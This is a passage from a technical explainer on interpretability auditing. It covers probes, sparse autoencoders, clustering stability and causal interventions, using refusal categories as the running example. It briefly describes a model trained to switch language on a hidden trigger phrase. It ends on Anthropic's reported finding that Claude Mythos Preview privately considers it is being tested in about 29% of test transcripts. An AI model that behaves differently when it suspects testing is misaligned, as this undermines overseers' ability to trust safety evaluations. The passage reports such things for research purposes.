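In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about 6% of samples and others in only about three per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%. The recovered features were almost all common ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%, so an SAE can reconstruct activations quite well while missing most of the features.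 This matters to an auditor looking for a rare kind of refusal, because a good overall fit is weak evidence that the method would find it.

The planted features were independent of one another, unlike those in real networks. On another synthetic benchmark, whose features were correlated, TopK again did best. Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless suspect that its advantage is specific to artificial data, because frozen versions of TopK also scored close to trained ones on real activations. That inference seems weak, because if those scores can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, they can't show whether TopK recovered the real features.

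The auditor can plant groups in her own data. She takes activations from answered requests, divides them at random into four sets, adds a different small vector to each set and runs her usual analysis. She can vary the size of the vectors and the share of requests in each set to find out how distinct and how common a group must be for her method to detect it. If the method misses planted groups that make up 2% of requests, its failure to find a rare kind of refusal in the real data is little evidence that none exists.

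### When trained and random networks score alike

If a trained network and a random one get the same score, the score isn't evidence that training produced the structure. An auditor may have shown only that readers can explain her components. If readers explain components from random networks equally well, she has to withdraw her claim that training produced the four groups or find better evidence for it.

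The two networks may still contain different groups. Readers might find it as easy to explain groups based on vocabulary in the random network as groups based on reason for refusal in the trained one. The auditor can check this by computing the adjusted Rand index between the two groupings of the same requests. An index of 0.85 would suggest that her groups come mostly from the inputs or the architecture. An index of 0.05 would leave open the possibility that they come from training, but she should first check how well two fits to the trained network agree with each other.

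A tie with a random network doesn't refute the other claims. Groups that a network inherits from its input can still be real groups in the activations, and their names can be accurate. The network may also use them. For example, it could learn to refuse any request that contains a certain word. An untrained network's activations would separate those requests too, but only the trained network's later layers would turn the difference into a refusal. Beating random networks also doesn't establish that the network uses the groups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that even causal methods have produced plausible explanations of random networks.

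The comparison is most informative when a random network can't easily separate the inputs by their wording. The auditor could collect requests that share the same vocabulary but are refused for different reasons, or pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that use the same words in a different order. If her components still separate the reasons in the trained network but not in random ones, differences in vocabulary can't explain the result.

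## Repeat the search with new seeds, new data and other kinds of probe

Before the auditor compares her four kinds of refusal with groups from a random network, she needs to know how much they change when she repeats the analysis on the original network. Repetition mainly tests the distribution claim. She can change several things when she repeats it, and if the results disagree, the likely cause depends on which one she changed.

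| What to change | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|
| The probe's random seed | The fit stops at different solutions, or several groupings fit about equally well |
| The sample of requests | There is too little data, or several groupings nearly tie |
| The prompt set, such as new topics or wording | The groups follow the topics or wording of the first set |
| The layer | The groups exist in only part of the network |
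| The kind of probe | The groups depend on the first probe's assumptions, or the probes measure different things |
| The network, retrained from a new seed | Training doesn't reliably produce the groups, though the original network may still have them |

Agreement between neighbouring layers is weak evidence, since most of the vector carries over from one layer to the next. Overlapping samples cause a similar problem. Von Luxburg notes in *Clustering stability* (2010) that a small change to the data produces trivial agreement, while a large one can destroy the structure. Two random samples of 4,500 from the auditor's 5,000 requests would share about 4,050 of them. It would be more informative to fit a separate mixture to each half of the data and then sort the same new requests with both.

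### Scoring agreement

Component numbers are arbitrary, so we can't just count how many requests have the same number in both fits. The adjusted Rand index looks at pairs of requests instead. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that the first fit puts in the same group, $B$ the number for the second fit, and $S$ the number that both fits put together. For $n$ requests,

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

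$E$ is the value of $S$ that we would expect if the groups kept their sizes but had random members.

Suppose the first fit divides eight requests into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, and the second swaps requests 4 and 5. Each fit puts 12 pairs of requests in the same group, and the two fits share 6 of these pairs (three among requests 1 to 3 and three among 6 to 8). There are 28 possible pairs, so $E = 12 \times 12 / 28 = 5.14$ and the index is $(6 - 5.14)/(12 - 5.14)$, or about 0.13. That is close to chance, although six of the eight requests kept their group. With many requests in four equal groups, moving a third of each group evenly into the other three gives an index of about 0.31. The auditor should therefore also match the groups as well as possible and report the share of requests that moved.

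The index can stay high even when a small group is lost. If there are groups of 1,600, 1,600, 1,700 and 100 requests, and the group of 100 merges into the group of 1,700 while a different 100 requests split off from one of the groups of 1,600, the index is still about 0.94. To catch this, the auditor can compute the Jaccard index for each group and its best match. This is the number of requests in both groups divided by the number in either. It would be about 0.06 for the lost group.

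For directions, such as those in an SAE's dictionary, the usual measure is best-match cosine similarity. For each direction $u_i$ in one dictionary, we find the most similar direction in the other:

$$m_i = \max_j \cos(u_i, v_j).$$

Researchers report the average of $m_i$ or the share of directions whose $m_i$ reaches a threshold, often 0.7. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so 0.7 is far above chance, but matched directions can still be up to 46 degrees apart.

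A mean shared by all the activations can inflate the cosines between centres, so the auditor should subtract it before comparing the centres of her components. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) computed k-means centres for activations from Pythia-160m. The average cosine between different centres was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 once they subtracted the mean activation.

### Why repeatable groups can be wrong

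A clustering method can find the same groups in every sample even if the groups aren't real. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál studied methods that minimise an objective and come arbitrarily close to its true minimum as the sample grows. They proved that if only one grouping attains that minimum, two large samples will both give groupings close to it, and therefore close to each other, even when the number of groups is completely wrong.

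Their simplest example is a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which has no groups. For any number of groups, k-means has a single best solution, which divides the range into equal intervals. So if refused requests varied evenly in severity, a four-group fit would put its boundaries near 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 every time, and a nine-group fit would be just as repeatable with enough data.

More data can make an arbitrary split more repeatable, as another example shows. Suppose half the data lie evenly between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16, and we ask k-means for three groups although there are clearly two. It must split one of the intervals, and both choices are equally good, so the result changes from sample to sample. If slightly more than half the data lie in the second interval, splitting that one becomes the only best solution, and three groups become stable. With 51% of the data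 there, splitting the first interval would still be better in about 45% of samples of 100 points, but in almost no samples of 100,000.

Rakhlin and Caponnetto proved a similar result for k-means in *Stability of K-Means Clustering*. If the best solution is unique, the groups stay stable even if one replaces all the data. Ben-David (2008) showed that groups are stable when few points lie near their boundaries, but that a stable boundary can also run through a dense region. The auditor therefore still has to look for gaps between her groups.

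Instability is more informative than stability, at least with plenty of data. If large samples keep giving different groupings, the auditor has no basis for reporting one of them as the way the activations divide. Other groups may still exist. For example, a three-group fit to the two intervals can be unstable even though the intervals themselves are two distinct groups.

Runs also agree when they share an assumption. Every repeat of the auditor's fit returns four components because she asks for four. Selecting runs for agreement doesn't help either, because a shared bias also makes runs agree. Michael, Botha and Tenney selected this way, keeping whichever of five probes agreed best with the others.

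Runs can agree because they share a starting point, as happened with archetypal SAEs. Each dictionary direction in an archetypal SAE is a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually k-means centres. Its developers reported better agreement between runs than for ordinary SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung found that all the archetypal runs had started from the same dictionary, so they agreed perfectly before training began. When they gave each run a random start and trained on 50 million tokens, the average distance between dictionaries (one minus the best-match cosine) was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones. Two SAEs with frozen random dictionaries would also agree perfectly if they had the same random seed. A researcher can detect a shared start by plotting agreement from the first training step, not only at the end.

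### How far sparse autoencoders agree across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They counted a direction as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both matched the same direction in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

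Later studies used only the decoder weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each direction reappeared in the other runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on a small Pythia model.

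| Study and network | Dictionary size | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Directions shared with one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Directions shared with one other run | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average share of the 95 other runs with a match | about 75% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70m, 64 coefficients per token | 8,192 | Directions with a match in both other runs | 64% |
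| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70m, 256 coefficients per token | 8,192 | Directions with a match in both other runs | 3% |

These figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different networks and matching rules. The 3% figure is low partly because only 21% of the directions were active often enough to analyse, but even among those, only about 16% were stable.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report an agreement of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is an average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so it doesn't mean that 80% of directions recur. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 60% of directions matched perfectly and the other 40% had a cosine similarity of 0.5.

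The studies also disagree about which SAEs are most repeatable. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard design, which penalises large coefficients, while Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues also found TopK less consistent on GPT-2, where 76 to 81% of the standard SAEs' directions reappeared in at least 95% of runs, against 52% for TopK with 64 coefficients. But the standard SAEs explained less of the variance (83 to 86%, against 89%). Brzozowski and Chung mention differences in the number of inactive directions as a possible reason for the conflict.

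Directions that fail to recur can still be meaningful. In nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of directions appeared in only one run, and Paulo and Belrose found that many of these had good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 for predicting where it was active, although the direction paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10.

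Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The unstable directions in their runs lay mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace that was similar from run to run. To show how this could happen, they generated artificial data from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions lay in the same plane. SAEs recovered nearly all of the 80 in every run, but directions for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane, but with different axes each time, much like the rotated loadings in the mixture of factor analyzers. An auditor who finds unstable directions should therefore check whether the subspace they span is stable before discarding them.

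Unstable directions were also rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so a rare kind of refusal might fail to recur just because it is rare. Longer training reduces the share of directions that almost never recur, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

In this study, the share of stable directions was much smaller in a GPT-2 with random weights than in the trained network, even though explanations of the random network's directions could still score well. Repeatability is therefore a useful test for SAEs alongside explanation scores. The test may not work for a four-group mixture, because differences in vocabulary could produce the same few groups in every fit to a random network.

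Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds and treat SAE features as one approximate decomposition among several valid ones. The 42% and 30% figures support this advice. A single SAE isn't enough evidence for an auditor to say that a network has a particular feature.

### Circuits from resampled data

Some researchers look for circuits, small sets of connections in a network that together account for a behaviour. To score a connection, they replace the signal passing along it with the signal from an altered input and measure how much the output changes. They average the scores over many examples and keep the most important connections. Although this method intervenes on the network, the circuit it finds can still depend on the examples and settings.

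Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using fast approximations of the scores and three tasks, one of which was to complete a date range with a later year. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets, each a random sample with replacement from the original examples, and searched for a circuit with each. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. These three figures are hard to compare, because the bootstrap figure may be low (each bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples) and the paraphrasing average leaves out one task.

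Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the date task on the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of the seven combinations of settings tried gave circuits with nearly the same error (0.19 or 0.20). One of these circuits had 28 connections and another had 10, and their sizes and Jaccard index imply that they shared only three. So two circuits can reproduce the network's behaviour about equally well and still have mostly different connections, just as different groupings can have the same loss.

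Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They note that instability may come from noise that better methods could reduce, so it doesn't rule out a unique circuit.

### Do multilingual models think in English?

When a language model answers a question in Turkish, it might work in English at its middle layers and translate at the end. Earlier work found signs of this in Llama-2, a model trained mostly on English. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested whether the conclusion depends on the probe by applying different probes to the same activations in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The models ranged from mainly English to strongly multilingual and included Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B. On a multilingual question-answering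 benchmark, Llama-2 scored 27.7% and Apertus 53.1%.

Their first probe is a Gaussian mixture with one component per candidate language. At each layer, they took activations from up to 100 prompts per language, reduced the dimensions while keeping 98% of the variance, and fitted the Gaussians. The probe then gives the posterior probability of each language for an activation, using equal mixture weights.

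The researchers fixed the components in advance, so this probe can't find a state that isn't among them. Since a posterior only compares the components with one another, it could give one language a probability near 1 even if the model used a language-neutral code. The Gaussians also treat coordinates as independent, so small differences accumulate. For example, log-odds of 0.05 in favour of Turkish in each of 200 coordinates add up to 10, or a probability of 0.99995 against one rival. In one of the main tests, none of the 882 prompts was in English, and the probe could return "English" only because the researchers had included it as a candidate.

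The other two probes decode words from the activation. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer's activation, as if it were the last layer's, which gives a probability for every token. The tuned lens first applies a learned linear map that predicts the last layer's activation. For tasks with known answers, such as translating a word, the researchers added up, for each language, the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the answer. For open-ended text, they generated short continuations from the decoded probabilities and had a separate model identify their language.

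On the 882 question-answering prompts in ten languages, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the mixture did. The gap was widest from halfway to three-quarters of the way through the layers, and in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, where the mixture already favoured the prompt's language. The tuned lens also favoured the prompt's language. The choice of lens alone could therefore change the answer to "does this model think in English?"

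The mixture didn't always return the prompt's language either. In Aya-23, it temporarily shifted towards English in some layers. In Apertus, when it returned a different language from the prompt's, that language was almost never English. Switching between subject areas, or between base and instruction-tuned models, mattered much less than switching probes.

The researchers also followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through training, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. In Apertus, the results from both kinds of probe changed sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through. Afterwards, the average probability of the top language reached about 0.9 in the late layers. But the mixture and the logit lens still gave different top languages, so these high probabilities are little evidence that either probe had found the language the model works in.

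### When two probes disagree

One explanation for the disagreement is that at least one probe is wrong, and there are reasons to doubt all three. The logit lens uses the output matrix, which was made for the last layer, so it can give nonsense at earlier layers. The tuned lens is trained to predict the last layer, so it may return the language of the eventual output before the model has determined it. The mixture learns from activations labelled by input language, so it may respond to traces of Turkish script or Turkish tokens that persist through the layers.

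Bayazit and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the probes measure different things. An activation could contain a large trace of the Turkish input and a smaller part that points towards an English word. If the input trace has no effect on the output matrix's result, the logit lens will return English while the mixture returns Turkish, and both will be accurate about what they measure.

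Speech models provide a clearer example of this. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) identified the speaker from wav2vec2's activations with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures don't show which property accounts for more of the variance in the activations, because a property stored in one of 768 equally variable coordinates can be perfectly decodable and account for only 0.13% of the variance. To measure each property's contribution directly, they reversed the probe, predicting the activations from known properties and measuring how much worse the prediction became when they removed one. The two kinds of probe can rank properties differently and both be correct.

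In the latent-language study, we can't tell how much each explanation contributes because nobody knows which language, if any, the model uses internally. Either way, the evidence doesn't support an unqualified claim that these models think in English, but it does support narrower claims, such as that English words are easy to decode from Llama-2's middle layers.

An auditor could use the second explanation to excuse almost any disagreement, so she should decide before running a second probe whether it ought to find the same groups. If she expects both a mixture and an SAE to separate self-harm requests from violent ones, and only the mixture does, she should count that against the distribution claim.

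### Methods compared on known concepts

It's easier to judge disagreement about unknown groups if we know how the same methods perform on known ones. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) generated about 382,000 training sentences with labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They compared linear probes trained on the labels with several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they measured how strongly the best single feature or probe score correlated with the labels.

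The labelled probes generally did much better than the SAEs until the correlation between two of the concepts in the training data rose above 0.9. The best SAEs were usually TopK and a design that learns from differences between pairs of sentences. Most SAE features tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten of them. An auditor who looks for one "self-harm" direction in an SAE could therefore find only a fragment of the concept, and a second SAE might divide it differently.

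Mueller and colleagues also found that, even when concepts had separate features, increasing the best feature for one concept changed other concepts too. For TopK SAEs on Gemma with weakly correlated concepts, the effect on the intended concept averaged 0.45 times the combined effect on the others. The combined effect covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "science", so the average effect on each was smaller than the intended one.

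The auditor can run a similar test on her refused requests. She labels each request by a property she already knows, such as whether it is a question or a command, and checks how often her methods recover that property and agree with one another. If they agree well on it but not on the four kinds of refusal, she can rule out the explanation that her methods never agree. If they disagree on both, she can learn little from their disagreement about refusal.

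## Intervene to see whether the network uses the structure

The auditor's four groups could appear in every repeat of the analysis and still have no effect on what the network writes. To test whether the network uses the groups, she has to intervene. If it does use them, moving its representation of a refused request into another group should change how it refuses, while an equally large change that keeps the representation in the same group should not.

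### Three interventions and their controls

Let $h$ be a request's activation, $\mu_k$ the centre of component $k$, and $m$ the average of the four centres. The columns of $V$ and $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors.

| Intervention | New activation | Prediction if the network uses the groups | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from group $a$ to group $b$ | $h + \mu_b - \mu_a$ | The network still refuses, but in the way typical of group $b$ | Equally long moves in a random direction, or along the difference between two members of group $a$ |
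| Remove the directions that separate the centres | $h - VV^\top(h - m)$ | The network still refuses, but its replies no longer differ by group | Removing equally many directions with the same variance that don't separate the groups |
| Swap a subspace between two requests | $h_1 + PP^\top(h_2 - h_1)$ | The reply to request 1 becomes a refusal of request 2's kind | Swaps within a group, and a swap of the whole activation |

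Four centres differ along at most three directions, so removing those three gives all the groups the same centre.

Suppose the auditor moves 200 refused requests from "illegality" to "self-harm". People who don't know which replies she altered then count how many offer a helpline, and the share rises from 4% to 50%. If random moves of the same length leave the share at 5%, that is encouraging but weak evidence, because random moves are almost perpendicular to any particular direction the network uses. Moves along differences between real requests in the "illegality" group are a harder test. If those raise the share to 45%, the effect has little to do with her groups.

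Both controls could still miss an effect of topic. Adding $\mu_b - \mu_a$ might make the network treat the request as being about self-harm, even if the network has no separate kinds of refusal. To check, she can take requests the network answered on the same two topics, compute the difference between their average activations, and add that difference, scaled to the same length, to the refused requests instead. If it works as well, topic is enough to explain the result.

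### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

A successful swap doesn't prove that the network normally uses the swapped direction, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$. Its hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

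Swapping the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the swap does not change the third value, which carries the input to the output. The swap uses a difference in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second one.

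Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The network relies partly on the position of the repeated name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for this position. DAS trains a direction so that swapping it changes the output as desired. The table shows how much of the network's preference for the right name each swap removed. A figure above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

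| What they swapped | Values inside layer 8's MLP | Activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, swapping the values along the learned direction had a substantial effect, but swapping all the values slightly strengthened the right answer. A third swap, which left out the part of the direction that the MLP's output ignores, lost most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. All three swaps worked on the activation after the layer, so DAS can also find directions that the network does use.

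Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them developed. They argue that these effects are facts about the network's geometry and that the test for an illusion can reject good directions. In the copying network, part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which carries the input, is disconnected in the same geometric sense. When they removed that part, swapping from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

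That result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap requires, the output is 5 again. The same happens with the illusory direction, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this example either way. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial, because rotating the hidden coordinates exchanges the roles of the two directions.

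Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if changing it alone doesn't change the prediction, because several components often contribute to the same signal. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object to this because they expect such directions to fail on other facts. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

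The −8% is the most useful number for an auditor, whether or not "illusion" is the right word, because it shows that the MLP's normal response to the other sentence does not push the network towards the other name.

### Compare with a swap of the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two inputs' activations, and let $w$ measure how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, swapping the whole activation changes the output by $w^\top \Delta$, while swapping only a unit direction $d$ changes it by

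$$(w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole activation. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the whole activation has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. With $w = (0, 1)$, the whole activation has no effect, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, again through the dormant pathway.

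Training a direction to have a large effect tends to produce such halfway directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in six small language models and compared them with whole-activation swaps at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence region. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review. Swapping the whole activation at the review's verb in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as switching the entire input would, while swapping the learned direction moved it 86% as far.

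Just before the output, swapping the whole activation has the same effect as switching the input. Directions trained there with the usual objective had a median effect 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the directions to match the effect of switching the input, the median deviation from that effect was 3%, so most of the excess came from the usual objective.

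The auditor's centre differences are less prone to this problem because she computes them from activations without optimising them to change the output. She should still swap whole activations between requests from different groups. If the swaps have little effect but moving between centres has a large one, she has shown only what the network can be made to do, which may differ from what it does with real requests. A swap could also have little effect because two parts that the network uses cancel out, although Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely to be common.

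### Flexible maps can match almost any algorithm

Researchers sometimes make the stronger claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. To test it, they map each activation to new coordinates and assign one block of them to a variable in the algorithm. They swap that block between inputs, map the result back to an activation and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap.

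DAS only allows maps that amount to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, a map with 100% accuracy exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
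- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to represent the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because each activation identifies its input exactly, so a flexible enough map can send every combination of swapped blocks to some activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

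Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that can't solve the task. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a similar name-completion task, with the order of the names as the variable. A nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on held-out sentences even when the models had random weights. Rotations came close to full accuracy only once the largest model had finished training. Restricting the map therefore makes the test more informative but assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be wrong for some concepts.

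The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Still, the results with random weights show that success on held-out examples isn't enough to show that the network uses the structure. An auditor who intervenes through a nonlinear probe should therefore repeat the whole procedure on a random network. Simpler edits through SAEs also leave room for doubt, since SAEs with partly frozen random directions sometimes matched fully trained ones on causal editing.

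### Several explanations can pass the same test

Simple networks and simple algorithms don't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

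They found 85 circuits in this network that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 535.8 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate variables of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 matches between variables and neurons that passed every intervention, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations contradict one another about which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it runs.

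When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of matches that passed every intervention rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, so large models that perform many tasks might have fewer explanations per task. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to language models, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

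An explanation can therefore pass its test even when a contradictory one passes too, just as different mixtures can fit the same data equally well. The auditor should run the same interventions on at least one rival grouping, such as four groups based on topic or length. If moving requests between those groups changes the kind of refusal just as reliably, her results don't favour the "violence" and "self-harm" groups over the rival ones.

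### When the effect doesn't match the label

Researchers often try to confirm their label for an SAE direction by pushing activations along it at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that other strengths can reveal something different.

One direction in Gemma-2-2B-it was labeled by when it was most active, which was when the model disclaimed human experience and compared itself with people. Without an intervention, 97% of replies to three introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. A moderate push against the direction lowered this to 61%, which fits the label. But the model also spoke as "we" in every reply, up from 6%. The replies were still fluent, and their vocabulary was almost as varied as usual. The label therefore misses much of what changing the direction does.

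A similar direction in Qwen3-1.7B gave less clear results. Disclaimers fell from 88% to 34% with a moderate push along the direction, but they also fell to 3% with a strong push against it, so general disruption could have caused both drops. The moderate push gave the model a contemplative voice, but only 12 of 96 replies passed a check for repetition and variety, versus 89 without a push. A standard detector for broken text flagged none of these replies. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 directions in Qwen and found no other such coherent change, so these two examples don't show how common the problem is.

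The auditor should therefore try several strengths in both directions and read the replies to see what replaces the expected behaviour. She should also check that the text stays coherent, because an intervention that makes the model's text incoherent will also stop it from offering a helpline.

### When a used signal stays hidden

Probes can miss a signal that the network uses. Gaperon-8B is a language model that its developers trained to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed this signal through the model's 32 layers. Probes trained on ordinary French and English sentences mostly classified the triggered prompts as English in layers 17 to 26. But corrupting the last token's activation at any layer they chose removed essentially all of the shift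 towards French.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels perpendicular to the direction that separates French from English, but the evidence is limited because that direction was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. Corrupting a whole activation also removes everything else stored there, so it can't show where in the activation the signal lies. A probe trained to distinguish triggered from untriggered prompts might well have found the signal. The study covers a single model, but its probes returned "English" while the model was about to write French, which is another reason to be careful with claims that a model thinks in English.

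Interventions can also miss a signal if the network has more than one copy of it. Suppose later layers make the network suggest a helpline whenever either of two tokens carries a marker for self-harm. If both tokens carry the marker, removing it from one doesn't change the output, even though the network uses both. Makelov and colleagues mention a related problem, in which normally inactive components take over after an intervention.

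Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen may have found an example in Qwen. Pushing down any one of three directions left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Pushing down all three at the same strength kept the format but replaced the content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 replies. The same thing happened in 6 of 2,400 replies with random directions that distorted the activations equally, and in none of 360 with five other sets of three directions. It also happened in 1 of 90 replies when they pushed one direction twice as hard, which causes about the same distortion as pushing all three. The difference between 7 in 72 and 1 in 90 is suggestive, but it depends on very few replies.

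Before the auditor interprets a failed intervention, she should try one that ought to work. For example, she can move the activations of refused requests towards the average activation of answered ones. If the network still refuses them all, layer 12 or her method is probably unsuitable, and the failure to change the kind of refusal is little evidence about her groups. If the network starts answering, she can change the groups at several tokens or layers together, to check whether the first intervention failed because the network had copies of the group information elsewhere.

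### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Joshi and colleagues distinguish the average effect of an intervention from its effect on one input. If moving 200 requests makes helplines more common, that doesn't show that the network refused any specific request because of its group. To find that out, the auditor would have to intervene on that request, and the result would apply only to it.

In the table below, a structure is readable if a probe recovers it on new requests better than the probe's controls do. It is effective if an intervention changes the replies as predicted and the intervention's controls don't.

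| | Effective under intervention | Not effective under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The network's output depends on the structure for the requests, layer and strengths tested. Another grouping may do equally well, and the name needs separate evidence. | The activations contain the information, but nothing shows that later layers use it. Copies elsewhere could be hiding its use. |
| Not readable | Something in the altered part affects the output, but the probe doesn't detect it. If swapping whole activations has no effect, the intervention may have created the effect itself. | There is no evidence for the structure or its use. This counts against it only if the same methods can detect a known or planted signal of similar strength. |

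## Judge an audit that relies on a concept defined by a probe

Even if the auditor's interventions work, and moving activations into her "self-harm" group makes the network offer a helpline, the group's name could be wrong. For example, the group might contain activations from short first-person requests in general. The name therefore needs its own tests, especially when an audit's conclusion depends on it. AI developers now publish such conclusions, for example about how often a model internally treats a conversation as a test.

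### Unspoken awareness of tests in Claude Mythos Preview

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic tried to measure such recognition in Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it gave to a small group of partners in April 2026. The summary of findings in the model's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on its abilities and safety, reports evidence that the model "privately considers the possibility that it's being tested" in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests.

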